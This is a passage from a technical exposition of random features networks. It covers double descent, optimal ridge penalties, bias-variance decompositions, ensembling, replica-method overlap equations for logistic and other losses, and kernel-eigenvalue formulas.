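This is a fraction x/ψ2 of the excess error, or 71% in the example. A wider network spreads the same corrections over more units, so the sum of squares shrinks. Mei and Montanari treat the penalty term (N/d)Σ_j a_j² as a measure of the model's complexity. In their simulation this term grows until N = n and then falls, so adding parameters beyond that point gives a less complex fit.

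Because g is less than 1, S stays positive even if F*² and τ² are both zero, so a noiseless linear target still produces a peak. The peak comes from D = 0, where the Hessian of Mei and Montanari's stationary function becomes singular.

In linear regression, the number of parameters can grow only if d does. For d > n, the variance of the minimum-norm fit has the same form as the width term in V, with d in place of N. The bias, F1²(1 − n/d), grows with d because n samples cover a smaller share of the directions in which β might point. In the network, N can grow while n/d stays fixed, so adding parameters does not make the task harder.

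### Tuning the ridge penalty

Choosing the best λ for each width removes the peak, and the error then falls steadily as the network grows. Mei and Montanari saw this in plots for ReLU networks with ten samples per dimension, and expect it to hold more generally. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, cite a proof by Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors that the best ridge penalty removes double descent in a linear regression model, even for finite samples.

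For the random features model, the reduced formulas give a short proof for the limiting error. Fix x, and therefore g and h, and let ψ1 increase. The fixed-point equation continues to hold if the penalty is

λ̄ = (ψ1 − h)(ψ2 − h)/(ψ1ψ2x),

which stays non-negative. With x fixed, V is a ratio of two linear functions of ψ1, and its derivative is −ψ2(h − g²)²/D². The derivative of B is also negative, because ψ2 ≥ h > g². So whatever penalty is best at one width, some penalty at a larger width gives a smaller error.

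The table shows the limiting test error for the same example (ReLU, n = 3d, F1² = 1, τ² = 0.5).

| N/n | No ridge | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.120 | 0.559 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.834 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.404 | 0.257 |
| → ∞ | 0.189 | 0.186 |

At N = n the best penalty is λ ≈ 0.076, far above the 0.001 that gave an error of 2.05 in the earlier example. Lin and Dobriban find that double descent can also persist in their networks when the penalty is small and fixed.

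Even with the best ridge penalty, the variance alone can rise before it falls. Lin and Dobriban prove this for a two-layer linear network whose first layer is a random orthogonal projection. With N/d fixed, the variance decreases steadily as d/n grows if N/d < 0.5, but rises and then falls if N/d ≥ 0.5.

### Self-induced regularisation

In the last row of the table, the best ridge penalty makes almost no difference. A very wide network behaves as if it had a ridge penalty even at λ = 0, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation.

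It comes from the matrix ZZᵀ of feature products between training samples. As N/d grows, ZZᵀ/ψ1 approaches

μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I,

apart from a constant in every entry. The nonlinear parts of the features contribute μ*² on the diagonal, where each sample meets itself, and almost nothing between different samples. The ridge penalty adds another ψ2λ to the diagonal. Dividing by μ1² gives XXᵀ/d + rI with

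r = (μ*² + ψ2λ)/μ1² = (1 + λ̄ψ2)/ζ².

This is the matrix for linear ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty r. The nonlinear parts of a new input's features are also almost uncorrelated with those of the training samples, so the network makes the same prediction as this linear regression.

The fixed-point equation leads to the same conclusion. As ψ1 → ∞ it becomes ψ2 − h = ψ2λ̄x, and eliminating x gives

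(ψ2 − g)(1 − g) = rg.

In linear ridge regression, M = F1²(1 − rm). Setting g = 1 − rm turns the fixed-point equation for m into this one, and the two test errors also agree.

With λ = 0, the effective penalty is r = 1/ζ², or 0.363 for ReLU. This explains how the network can fit every training label exactly and still predict like a regularised model. Its nonlinear features correct the linear fit at the training inputs and have almost no effect elsewhere. Mei and Montanari give the order of magnitude of the extra diagonal term as the variance of σ(G), which is 0.341 for ReLU. Only the nonlinear share of that variance, μ*² = 0.091, acts as a penalty, because the linear share belongs to the XXᵀ/d term.

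### When zero ridge is best

The best value of r follows from the eigenvalues s of XᵀX/d. Apart from the constant F*², the test error of linear ridge regression is the average over these eigenvalues of

[F1²r² + (F*² + τ²)s]/(s + r)².

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is

2s(F1²r − F*² − τ²)/(s + r)³.

Its sign is the same for every positive eigenvalue. The error therefore falls until r = (F*² + τ²)/F1² = 1/ρ and then rises, for any number of samples.

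A network with λ ≥ 0 can only reach values of r from 1/ζ² upwards. If ρ > ζ², the self-induced penalty is already larger than the ideal one, and the best choice is λ = 0. If ρ < ζ², the best choice makes (1 + λ̄ψ2)/ζ² equal to 1/ρ, which gives

λ̄ = (ζ²/ρ − 1)/ψ2.

The critical signal-to-noise ratio is therefore ζ², whatever the sample size. For ReLU it is 2.75, so zero ridge is best when the linear part of the target accounts for more than 73% of the label variance. The nonlinear part counts as noise here, so a positive ridge can be best even when the labels have no added noise. An activation closer to linear has a weaker self-induced penalty and a higher critical ratio, about 10.6 for erf.

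Mei and Montanari prove that such a threshold exists, but they write it as

ρ* = (ω0² − ω0)/((1 − ψ2)ω0 + ψ2),

where ω0 = −ζ²x at λ = 0. This looks as if it depends on ψ2. With u = ζ²x, the right-hand side becomes u(1 + u)/(ψ2 + (ψ2 − 1)u). The fixed-point equation at λ = 0 is u/ζ² + u/(1 + u) = ψ2, and multiplying it by 1 + u gives

u(1 + u)/ζ² = ψ2 + (ψ2 − 1)u.

Hence ρ* = ζ². Their longer expression for the best penalty simplifies in the same way to the one above.

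Formulas (40) and (41) in the preprint, which state this result, mistakenly swap the two cases, giving zero ridge for ρ < ρ* and a positive ridge for ρ > ρ*. The journal version repeats the error in (5.25) and (5.26). The text before the formulas is correct in both versions.

For very wide ReLU networks with ten samples per dimension and F1² = 1, the ideal r at ρ = 5 is 0.2. The self-induced penalty is already 0.363, so zero ridge is best. It gives an error of 0.0220, barely above the 0.0217 that r = 0.2 would give. At ρ = 1/5, the ideal r is 5, which requires λ̄ ≈ 1.28, or λ ≈ 0.116. This ridge lowers the error from 0.511 to 0.348, but at ρ = 5 it would raise the error about sixfold, to 0.136.

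### Where the peak comes from

For a linear target, Mei and Montanari describe F1²B as bias and τ²V as variance, and conclude that both diverge at N = n. Their bias is the squared error that remains after averaging the network's output over the label noise, with the training inputs and the first layer held fixed, so it includes all the variation from the random draw of those inputs and that layer.

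d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separate these contributions by averaging over one source of randomness after another:

- The noise variance is the variance of the output f(x) over the label noise, for given training inputs and first layer.
- The initialisation variance is the variance over the first layer, after averaging over the noise.
- The sampling variance is the variance over the training inputs, after averaging over the noise and the first layer.
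- The bias is the squared difference between the target and the average over everything.

d'Ascoli and colleagues use the replica method to calculate each term of the generalisation error, and they find that the results agree very well with numerical estimates at d = 200. As λ → 0, the noise and initialisation variances diverge at N = n, while the sampling variance and the bias have a kink there and stay constant for larger N. They conclude that noise and initialisation cause the peak.

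Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that this conclusion depends on the order of averaging. If one averages over the training data first and the first layer last, the variance attributed to the first layer stays finite and the variance attributed to sampling diverges.

Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice by treating all sources alike, as in the analysis of variance. For two sources, the training data and the first layer, they attribute to the data the variance of the output that remains after averaging over the first layer, and to the first layer the variance that remains after averaging over the data. The rest of the total variance is the interaction, which the two sources produce together beyond what each produces alone. Adlam and Pennington extend this scheme to three sources by splitting the data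 into inputs and label noise, and show that it is the only decomposition that treats the sources symmetrically and in which the terms for any subset of sources add up to the variance that the subset explains.

They use random matrix theory to calculate every term for the random features model. With the constants of the running example and no ridge penalty, their formulas give the following values.

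| Contribution to the test error | N = 1.1n | N = 2n | N = 4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Training inputs | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| First layer | 0.109 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| Inputs and first layer together | 1.340 | 0.092 | 0.023 |
| Inputs and noise together | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Inputs, first layer and noise together | 5.000 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Total | 6.638 | 0.834 | 0.404 |

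The bias in the table is F1²(1 − g)², because averaging the prediction over the training inputs, first layer and label noise leaves the linear function g⟨β, x⟩. Adlam and Pennington prove that without a ridge penalty this bias never increases with width. At N = n, the only terms that diverge are the interaction between the inputs and the first layer, and the interaction of both with the label noise. The peak therefore occurs even without label noise, though noise makes it higher.

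The table also explains the earlier verdicts. Mei and Montanari's bias is the sum of the first four rows, so it contains one of the diverging terms. The initialisation variance of d'Ascoli and colleagues contains the same term, because it combines the rows for the first layer alone and for inputs and first layer together. The calculations agree, and the disagreement is over whether to call the interaction bias or variance. d'Ascoli and colleagues accept Mei and Montanari's definition for a given set of random features, but they take the first layer to represent the random starting weights of a trained network, so they think variation in it should count as variance.

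Lin and Dobriban independently found the same kind of decomposition for networks with an orthogonal first layer, and derived its components rigorously in the linear case. In one of their examples, with N = 0.8d and a small ridge, the interaction between samples and initialisation is the largest component at N = n. Their first layer is not Gaussian and the network in this example has no nonlinear activation, so the result does not depend on the details of Mei and Montanari's model.

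A plausible mechanism is that near N = n an exact fit needs very large output weights along the smallest singular directions of Z. Those directions depend jointly on the samples and the hidden units. A new draw of either changes the direction of the resulting errors, so averaging cancels them.

### Averaging several networks

This account leads to a testable prediction. If an interaction causes the peak, averaging over either of its two sources should be enough to suppress it. d'Ascoli and colleagues average the outputs of K networks that share a training set but have independent first layers. Every term that involves the first layer then shrinks by a factor of K. Without a ridge and for N > n, the error of the average is therefore

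R∞ + S·n/(K(N − n)).

In Adlam and Pennington's simulations with d = n = 200, the peak shrinks as K goes from 1 to 2 to 10, as predicted. They also average networks trained on independent training sets, which they call bagging, and the peak shrinks again. One would not expect this second result from the labels "noise" and "initialisation" alone, so it favours the symmetric account.

Adlam and Pennington also calculate how best to divide a fixed number of trained networks between new training sets and new first layers. The ideal ratio of training sets to first layers is the sum of the terms that involve only the data, divided by the term for the first layer alone. With the values in the table, this ratio is about 1.5 at N = 1.1n and 6.7 at N = 4n. It has limited practical use, since anyone with several independent training sets could pool them.

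Averaging K networks of width N gives a different error from training one network of width KN. At N = 2n in the running example, two averaged networks have an error of 0.511, while one network of twice the width has 0.404. Below the threshold, averaging can do better, because doubling the width of a network with N = n/2 puts it exactly on the peak. d'Ascoli and colleagues add that averaging takes less computation, because ridge regression has to invert an N × N matrix. In their example with n = d and little noise, averaging infinitely many networks with almost no ridge also gives a lower error than a single network with the best ridge at every width they plot.

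For N < n, even averaging the predictions of infinitely many networks doesn't give the same result as one very wide network. The average behaves like kernel regression with a larger ridge penalty, which grows without bound as N/n → 0.

### Comparison with a linear model

In all of these results, the network learns only the linear part of its target. With the best ridge penalty, its error falls towards a limit as width grows, and linear ridge regression on the original inputs with r = 1/ρ has an error no higher than that limit. So in the proportional regime, no random features network of any width has a lower limiting error than a well-tuned linear model with d parameters.

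In the running example, ordinary least squares on the original inputs has an error of 0.25. A random features network with N = 4n and the best ridge has an error of 0.257, even though it has 1,200 output weights when d = 100. Extra width helps here because it removes the error that the random first layer introduced. It does not give the network better features, so the advantage of very wide networks in this model is not evidence that wide trained networks learn better features.

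d'Ascoli and colleagues looked at what changes when the weights can move. They trained five-layer networks on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 image collection, with each image reduced to ten numbers. Multiplying the network's output by a large factor α keeps the weights close to their starting values, because a small change in the weights is then enough to fit the data. With α = 100, the average of 20 networks had a roughly constant error beyond the threshold, as the random features model predicts. With α = 10, the weights moved further. The error of the average then dipped near the threshold and rose again as the networks became wider, which d'Ascoli and colleagues tentatively attribute to feature learning.

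## Overlap equations for logistic and other convex losses

Logistic regression has no explicit solution like ridge regression's, so its test error can't be computed from the traces of a resolvent. Gerace and colleagues instead work with the overlaps from the start. For any convex loss, they replace the search for N output weights with a search for the stationary point of a function of ten numbers.

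### Three overlaps

It is convenient here to write the output weights as a_j = w_j/√N, so that

f(x) = Σ_j w_jσ(⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d)/√N.

Training minimises

L(w) = Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + (λ′/2)Σ_j w_j²,

where ℓ(y, z) is the loss for predicting z when the label is y. It could be the squared loss (y − z)²/2 or, for labels ±1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)). The activation has mean μ0 = 0, as the sign function, erf and tanh do. The labels depend on the input only through ν = ⟨β, x⟩, possibly with noise, and β has length 1.

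Let s = Σ_j w_jθ_j/√N. The linear part of the network's output is then μ1⟨s, x⟩/√d. Gerace and colleagues use three overlaps:

- q_w = ‖w‖²/N, the mean squared output weight;
- q_s = ‖s‖²/d, the size of the linear part, up to the factor μ1²;
- m_s = ⟨s, β⟩/√d, the alignment of the linear part with β.

By Gaussian equivalence, ν and f(x) are jointly Gaussian on a fresh input. The variance of ν is 1, and the other two entries of the covariance matrix are

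M = μ1m_s and Q = μ1²q_s + μ*²q_w.

Any test error is an average over these two variables, such as 1 − 2M + Q for squared error and a linear target. If the labels are sign(ν) and the network predicts the sign of f(x), the fraction of misclassified inputs is

(1/π)arccos(M/√Q).

This is the angle between the two variables divided by π, so doubling all the output weights does not change it.

### The replica calculation

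The replica method turns the minimisation into an integral. Give each weight vector w a probability density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), which physicists call a Gibbs measure with temperature T. Its normalising constant is

Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw.

As T → 0 the density concentrates on the minimiser, and −T log Z approaches the minimum of L. We therefore need the average of log Z over training sets. The logarithm makes this average hard to calculate, but it satisfies

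E[log Z] = lim (1/r) log E[Zʳ] as r → 0.

For a whole number r, Zʳ is an integral over r copies of the weight vector that share the same training data. Averaging over the data first simplifies this integral because, for fixed weights, the samples are independent and the average is a product of n identical factors. Each factor contains ν and the r outputs of the copies on a single input. Gaussian equivalence makes these r + 1 variables jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends only on the overlaps of the copies with β and with one another. Gerace and colleagues assume that this remains true for weights drawn from the Gibbs measure.

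The integral over rN weights thus becomes an integral over a few overlaps. Its integrand is exp(NΦ), because both the product over samples and the volume of weight vectors with given overlaps are exponential in N. For large N, only the stationary point of Φ matters. Calculating the volume introduces one conjugate variable for each overlap. These conjugate variables act like Lagrange multipliers and are marked with hats in the equations below.

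So far r is a whole number. To continue to r → 0, Gerace and colleagues assume replica symmetry, which means every copy has the same m_s and squared lengths, and every pair of copies has the same overlaps. The function Φ then contains r only as an ordinary number, so the limit is straightforward.

Finally, as T → 0, the copies converge to the minimiser, and the difference between a copy's squared length and its overlap with another copy shrinks in proportion to T. Dividing this difference by T gives a finite limit, V_s for the vector s and V_w for w.

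Three steps are not rigorous: Gaussian equivalence for weights drawn from the Gibbs measure, the continuation from whole-number r to the limit r → 0, and the assumption of replica symmetry. Gerace and colleagues consider replica symmetry justified for convex losses with λ′ > 0, because L then has a single minimiser and all copies converge to it.

### The effect of a single sample

In the limit T → 0, a sample with label y contributes

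ℳ(y, ω) = min_z { (z − ω)²/(2γ) + ℓ(y, z) }, where γ = μ1²V_s + μ*²V_w.

This is the expression from Hu and Lu's proof of Gaussian equivalence, with ω denoting the prediction of a network trained without the sample. The minimising z, written η(y, ω), is the prediction after training on the sample. The function η is called the proximal operator of the loss, and ℳ is the Moreau envelope.

For the squared loss, η = (ω + γy)/(1 + γ). For the logistic loss, η has no closed form and solves

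η = ω + γy/(1 + e^(yη)).

The table gives η for the label y = 1 and γ = 2.

| Prediction ω without the sample | η, squared loss | η, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.33 | −1.40 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3.09 |

The last row shows the main drawback of squared loss for classification. A prediction of 3 is already on the correct side, but the squared loss pulls it back towards 1, while the logistic loss hardly changes it.

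### The equations

Let η′ be the derivative of η with respect to ω. The loss enters the equations through three averages:

J1 = E[1 − η′]/γ,

J2 = E[(η − ω)²]/γ²,

J3 = E[(ν − Mω/Q)(η − ω)]/(γ(1 − M²/Q)).

Here ν and ω are jointly Gaussian with variances 1 and Q and covariance M, and y is the label that belongs to ν. These averages determine the conjugate variables:

V̂_s = ψ2μ1²J1, q̂_s = ψ2μ1²J2, m̂_s = ψ2μ1J3,

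V̂_w = (ψ2/ψ1)μ*²J1, q̂_w = (ψ2/ψ1)μ*²J2.

The first layer enters only through the eigenvalues t of the d × d matrix ΘᵀΘ/N. With u = λ′ + V̂_w and z = u/V̂_s, let K be the average of t/(t + z) over these eigenvalues and K₂ the average of t²/(t + z)². The remaining equations are

V_s = K/V̂_s, m_s = m̂_sK/V̂_s,

V_w = (1 − K/ψ1)/u,

q_s = (m̂_s² + q̂_s)K₂/V̂_s² + q̂_w(K − K₂)/(uV̂_s),

q_w = q̂_w(ψ1 − 2K + K₂)/(ψ1u²) + (m̂_s² + q̂_s)(K − K₂)/(ψ1uV̂_s).

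Gerace and colleagues write the two averages with the Stieltjes transform of ΘᵀΘ/N, whose value at −z is (1 − K)/z. For Gaussian first-layer weights, K is the root below min(1, ψ1) of

(1 − K)(ψ1 − K) = ψ1zK,

which is a form of the Marčenko–Pastur equation, and K − K₂ = ψ1zK/(1 + ψ1 + ψ1z − 2K).

The original paper's equations for squared loss with ±1 labels contain a misprint. The coefficient of M in q̂_w is missing a factor of √2 and should be the same as in q̂_s.

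### What stationarity gives

All ten equations are stationarity conditions of one function,

P = V_sq̂_s − V̂_sq_s + ψ1(V_wq̂_w − V̂_wq_w) + 2m_sm̂_s + 2ψ2E[ℳ] − (m̂_s² + q̂_s)K/V̂_s − q̂_w(ψ1 − K)/(λ′ + V̂_w).

Setting the derivatives of P with respect to the hatted variables to zero gives the equations for V_s, V_w, m_s, q_s and q_w. Doing the same for the unhatted variables gives the other five equations. At the stationary point, P is the limit of 2/d times the minimum of L.

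Because P is stationary in all ten variables, its derivative with respect to the penalty needs only the explicit dependence on λ′. The penalty appears only in the sum λ′ + V̂_w, and the condition for V̂_w fixes the derivative of those terms. The result is

dP/dλ′ = ψ1q_w = ‖w‖²/d.

Differentiating the minimum of L directly with respect to λ′ gives the same answer, since λ′ multiplies ‖w‖²/2 in L. Subtracting the penalty leaves the average training loss per sample, (P − λ′ψ1q_w)/(2ψ2).

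The same argument applies to a single sample. The slope of ℳ with respect to ω is (ω − η)/γ, because the movement of the minimiser has no first-order effect on ℳ, so the equations contain η but no derivative of the loss.

### Back to ridge regression

For the squared loss, η′ = 1/(1 + γ), so J1 = 1/(1 + γ) whatever the labels are. The equations for V_s, V_w and their conjugates then contain neither M nor Q, so they can be solved first. This is why the earlier fixed-point equation for x does not involve the target.

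To recover that equation, set g = V̂_sV_s and x = ψ1V̂_wV_w. The equation for V_s gives g = K, and adding g and x gives

g + x = ψ2γ/(1 + γ).

This is h, so 1 − h/ψ2 = 1/(1 + γ) and V̂_w = μ*²(ψ2 − h)/ψ1. The equation for V_w becomes λ′x = V̂_w(ψ1 − h). Inserting V̂_w and λ′ = ψ2λ gives

(ψ1 − h)(ψ2 − h) = ψ1ψ2λ̄x.

For Gaussian first-layer weights, the equation for K becomes g = ζ²x/(1 + ζ²x), which completes the reduction. For a linear target, the remaining average is J2 = (R + τ²)/(1 + γ)². J2 is the mean squared residual on the training set, and (1 + γ)² is the factor that appears in generalised cross-validation.

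The ratio V̂_s/(ψ1V̂_w) is ζ² for every loss, so the relation between g and x does not change. For a general loss, the sum h = g + x becomes ψ2E[1 − η′], which still measures how strongly the fitted values respond to small changes, per input dimension. But for the logistic loss η′ depends on ω and y, so its average depends on M and Q, and all the equations have to be solved together.

### Solving the equations

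A program can iterate on M, Q and γ alone:

```
M = 0.1; Q = 1; gamma = 1
repeat:
    compute J1, J2, J3 from M, Q, gamma
    compute the five variables with hats
    u = lambda' + Vhat_w;  z = u/Vhat_s
    compute K, K2, then V_s, V_w, m_s, q_s, q_w
    M_new     = mu1*m_s
    Q_new     = mu1^2*q_s + mustar^2*q_w
    gamma_new = mu1^2*V_s + mustar^2*V_w
    replace M, Q, gamma by (old + new)/2
until the changes are negligible
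```

Averaging the old and new values, called damping, suppresses oscillations without changing the fixed point. If the iteration still oscillates, giving the new values less weight usually helps.

For labels sign(ν), the averages reduce to integrals over ω. Given ω, the label is +1 with probability Φ(c), where Φ is the normal distribution function and c = Mω/√(Q(Q − M²)). With φ for the normal density,

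J3 = E[φ(c)(η(1, ω) − η(−1, ω))]/(γ√(1 − M²/Q)).

For the logistic loss, η lies between ω and ω + γy, so bisection finds it reliably. Its derivative with respect to ω is η′ = 1/(1 + γℓ″), with ℓ″ = 1/(4cosh²(η/2)).

A small change per pass does not prove convergence, as the earlier example of naive iteration near N = n showed. The derivative of P provides an independent test. The difference in P between solutions at two nearby penalties, divided by the difference in λ′, should equal ψ1q_w. Running the program with the squared loss and comparing it with the closed-form ridge results tests everything except the logistic averages.

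### The logistic peak

Gerace and colleagues compared the equations with simulations of logistic regression on sign features, with labels sign(ν), d = 200, n = 3d and λ′ = 10⁻³. The training loss and test error agree closely with the theory at every width they plot. The same holds when they replace the sign features with their Gaussian counterparts.

With a small penalty, the test error of logistic regression shows double descent, with the peak at the width where the training data become linearly separable rather than at N = n. For the squared loss, an exact fit has to satisfy n linear equations, which generally takes n weights. The logistic loss can be brought arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up any weights that classify every training sample correctly. Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, put the peak at N ≈ 0.4n for sign features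 with n = 3d. With 100 inputs and 300 samples, that is about 120 hidden units.

The position of the peak depends on n/d. When n/d is very small, the features are nearly independent of one another and of the labels. The peak is then at N = n/2, because n points with random labels are typically separable in more than n/2 dimensions (Cover, 1965). As n/d grows, the features carry more information about the labels, and fewer are needed to separate the classes.

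The logistic loss gives a lower test error than the squared loss at every width except in a small region around the logistic peak, both with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ and with the best penalty for each width. For very wide networks with the best penalty, Gerace and colleagues give errors of about 0.16 for the logistic loss and 0.17 for the squared loss.

The published values are described as the limit N/n → ∞, but the squared-loss value is too high for that. The linear part of sign(ν) has variance 2/π, and the remaining 1 − 2/π acts as noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2/(π − 2) ≈ 1.75. This equals ζ² for sign features, so an infinitely wide network needs no ridge penalty. In that case g ≈ 0.794, and the error is arccos(√g)/π ≈ 0.150. With the best ridge penalty at N = 8n, the equations give an error of 0.171. The published values therefore probably describe wide but finite networks. Either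 way, the logistic loss has only a small advantage.

Other losses differ mainly in the height of the peak. Dhifallah and Lu compared the hinge loss with the absolute loss |1 − yz|, with 5% of the labels flipped, n = 3d and λ′ = 10⁻⁴n/N. The absolute loss has a higher peak and a higher error. Like the squared loss, it penalises predictions that are correct by a wide margin.

### Orthogonal first-layer weights

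If Gaussian equivalence holds, the limiting error depends on the first layer only through the eigenvalues of ΘᵀΘ/N. Gaussian weights spread these eigenvalues over an interval. If N ≥ d, Θ can instead have orthogonal columns, scaled so that every eigenvalue equals 1 and K = 1/(1 + z). If N < d, it can have orthogonal rows, scaled so that N of the eigenvalues equal d/N and the rest are zero.

Gerace and colleagues find that orthogonal weights give a lower error than Gaussian ones at every width they plot, for both ridge and logistic regression. The error approaches its wide-network limit at a smaller width, and the logistic peak moves to a smaller N. Simulations at d = 256 with structured matrices from fast signal-processing transforms (Hadamard and discrete cosine) match the theoretical curve for random orthogonal matrices. Multiplying by these structured matrices also takes less computation.

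The overlap equations show why orthogonal weights give a lower test error than Gaussian weights. For sign features, a noiseless linear target, n = 2d, N = 4d and a vanishing penalty, the fit has h = 2 effective degrees of freedom per input dimension with either kind of weights. Of these 2, the linear parts of the features, which are the only useful parts here, account for 0.696 with Gaussian weights and 0.731 with orthogonal weights. Orthogonal weights reduce the test error from 0.427 to 0.350. Gaussian weights represent some directions of the input space more strongly than others, and the network fits the weakly represented directions less well.

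### Proofs by Gaussian comparison

The replica calculation gives the equations but does not prove them. For convex losses, proofs use an inequality that Yehoram Gordon found in the 1980s. It compares two optimisation problems:

min_w max_v { vᵀAw + ψ(w, v) },

min_w max_v { ‖v‖·aᵀw + ‖w‖·bᵀv + ψ(w, v) }.

The matrix A and the vectors a and b have independent standard Gaussian entries, and ψ is any continuous function that does not depend on A. Gordon's inequality implies that the optimal value of the first problem is unlikely to lie below the typical optimal value of the second. If ψ is convex in w and concave in v, and w and v range over bounded convex sets, it is also unlikely to lie above it, so the two optimal values have the same limit.

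To apply the comparison to training, we treat the n predictions as separate variables and enforce their definition with n multipliers, which form the vector v. The random features then appear only in the term vᵀAw. Because the labels depend on the inputs through ν, we first split off the direction β and apply the comparison to the rest. The second problem has n + N random numbers in place of a matrix with nN entries. We can optimise over the directions of w and v analytically, which leaves only a few lengths and overlaps as variables.

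Dhifallah and Lu carried this out for the network studied here and obtained an optimisation over four scalars. One scalar tracks the mean of the output, so the result also covers activations with μ0 ≠ 0. The result confirms Gerace and colleagues' predictions for Gaussian features. For the actual nonlinear features, they had to assume Gaussian equivalence, which Hu and Lu proved shortly afterwards for smooth, odd activations and smooth losses. Together, the two papers cover every step for logistic regression on tanh features. Hu and Lu's proof does not cover the sign function, which is odd but not smooth, so the agreement in Gerace and colleagues' simulations is still only numerical evidence.

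In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets with a teacher-student model*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) used the same inequality for Gaussian features with any covariance and for general convex losses and penalties. They also proved that the predictions on the training set are distributed like η(y, ω) with Gaussian ω. This explains the non-Gaussian training outputs that Hu and Lu observed, since η is nonlinear for the logistic loss.

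The proofs apply only to Gaussian features, and this restriction matters more for losses other than the squared loss. Loureiro and colleagues tested the equations for logistic regression on the task of telling animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The predictions did not match the simulations, and the distribution of the outputs differed from the theoretical one, especially in the tails. The same kind of prediction was accurate for images produced by a generative network.

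### Losses that are not convex

Some useful losses are not convex, such as Tukey's loss, which levels off for large residuals to limit the effect of outliers. With such a loss, the training objective may have many separate minima of nearly equal value. Two copies drawn from the Gibbs measure can lie near the same minimum or different ones, so their overlap can take several values. Replica symmetry assumes a single value, so it can give wrong results.

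Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved that the replica-symmetric formulas still hold for non-convex losses under a stability condition that physicists had conjectured. They consider regression directly on independent Gaussian inputs, without a hidden layer. With a ridge penalty the condition becomes

ψ2E[(1 − η′)²] < 1.

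This condition describes how a small disturbance of the predictions changes when it is passed to the weights and back. The disturbance shrinks if the left-hand side is below 1, which always holds for convex losses. For them, 1 − η′ lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot increase it, and ψ2E[1 − η′] is the effective number of parameters divided by d, which a positive penalty keeps below 1. For a non-convex loss, a small change in ω can cause a much larger change in η. Then η′ exceeds 1, and the average of (1 − η′)² can become large.

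The proof again starts from Gordon's inequality. Its one-sided form gives a lower bound on the minimum of the training objective and does not require convexity. To prove a matching upper bound, Vilucchio and colleagues construct weights that reach the lower bound using approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose progress in high dimension follows a few scalar equations. The stability condition guarantees that the algorithm converges. To obtain the overlaps of the minimiser, they add a small function of the overlaps to the objective and differentiate the minimum, as Hu and Lu did.

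The result requires η to be a Lipschitz function of ω, which rules out jumps. If the stability condition fails, the replica-symmetric formulas are known to be wrong, and a more complicated calculation is needed, in which the overlap between copies can take several values. No comparable theorem yet covers non-convex losses on random features, although Saeed and Montanari's universality result suggests that the analysis could again start from Gaussian features.

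### Training on gradients

The replica method also works when the training data contain more than labels. In scientific computing, a simulation often returns the gradient of the target at each input as well as its value. Fitting both is called Sobolev training. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the resulting test error for networks with a frozen first layer.

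Fisher and colleagues project each gradient onto k directions, with k fixed as d grows, and add the squared error in these k components to the loss. The loss on each sample then depends on 1 + k network outputs instead of one. The calculation needs a version of Gaussian equivalence that covers the outputs and their gradients jointly, which they support partly by simulation. They compute the remaining matrix traces with linear pencils.

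The test error here stays random in the limit because the alignment between the randomly chosen directions and the direction along which the target varies does too. Fisher and colleagues therefore predict a distribution of errors. For ReLU units with k = 1, d = 100 and n = 2.345d, the predicted mean and quartiles match those of 1,000 simulated runs.

The gradients also shift the interpolation threshold. Each sample supplies 1 + k equations, so by a simple count the threshold is at N = (1 + k)n. Near N = n, where ordinary training has its peak, a network trained with gradients still has too few weights to fit all its data. Which method is better therefore depends on the width. In the ReLU example, gradient data help mainly when the network has few units. For very wide networks, they improve the predicted gradients only slightly and make the predicted function values worse, even with noiseless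 training data.

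## Inputs with structure: equations written in kernel eigenvalues

The formulas for B and V assume that inputs vary equally in all directions. Real inputs such as images vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. It is also unclear which limit applies to a real dataset. For example, we cannot tell from 300 images of 784 pixels each whether n is proportional to d or to some power of d. For ridge regression, Defilippis and colleagues avoid both problems by writing the test error in terms of the eigenvalues of the kernel, so the input dimension d no longer appears.

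### Diagonalising the feature map

The output φ(x, θ) of a hidden unit depends on the input x and on the unit's weight vector θ. We can treat φ as an infinite matrix with a row for every input and a column for every weight vector, and decompose it as we would an ordinary matrix:

φ(x, θ) = Σ_k √κ_k u_k(x)v_k(θ).

The functions u_k are orthonormal for a random input x, meaning that E[u_k(x)u_l(x)] equals 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise. The functions v_k are orthonormal in the same sense for a random weight vector θ. The numbers κ_1 ≥ κ_2 ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the kernel K(x, x′) = E_θ[φ(x, θ)φ(x′, θ)], and κ_k measures how strongly u_k is present in the features. The target is Σ_k b_k u_k(x).

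The test error depends on the geometry of the inputs only through the κ_k and the b_k². Otherwise it depends only on the noise variance τ², n, N and the penalty λ′. The objective is Σ(y − f)² + λ′Σa_j² with f = Σa_jφ_j/√N, so λ′ = (n/d)λ for the network studied so far.

### Solving for ν2, ν1, bias and variance

For a positive number ν2, define

H = Σ_k κ_k/(κ_k + ν2) and H₂ = Σ_k κ_k²/(κ_k + ν2)².

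The fixed-point equation is

(N − H)(n − H) = Nλ′/ν2, with H < min(N, n).

Defilippis and colleagues write it with a square root, which squaring removes. As ν2 grows, H falls, so the left-hand side rises while the right-hand side falls. There is one solution, and bisection finds it. Without a penalty, the equation becomes H = min(N, n). The remaining quantities are explicit:

ν1 = ν2(1 − H/N),

Υ = (N/n)[(H/N)² + (1 − H/N)²H₂/(N − H₂)],

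χ = (H − H₂)/(ν2(N − H₂)),

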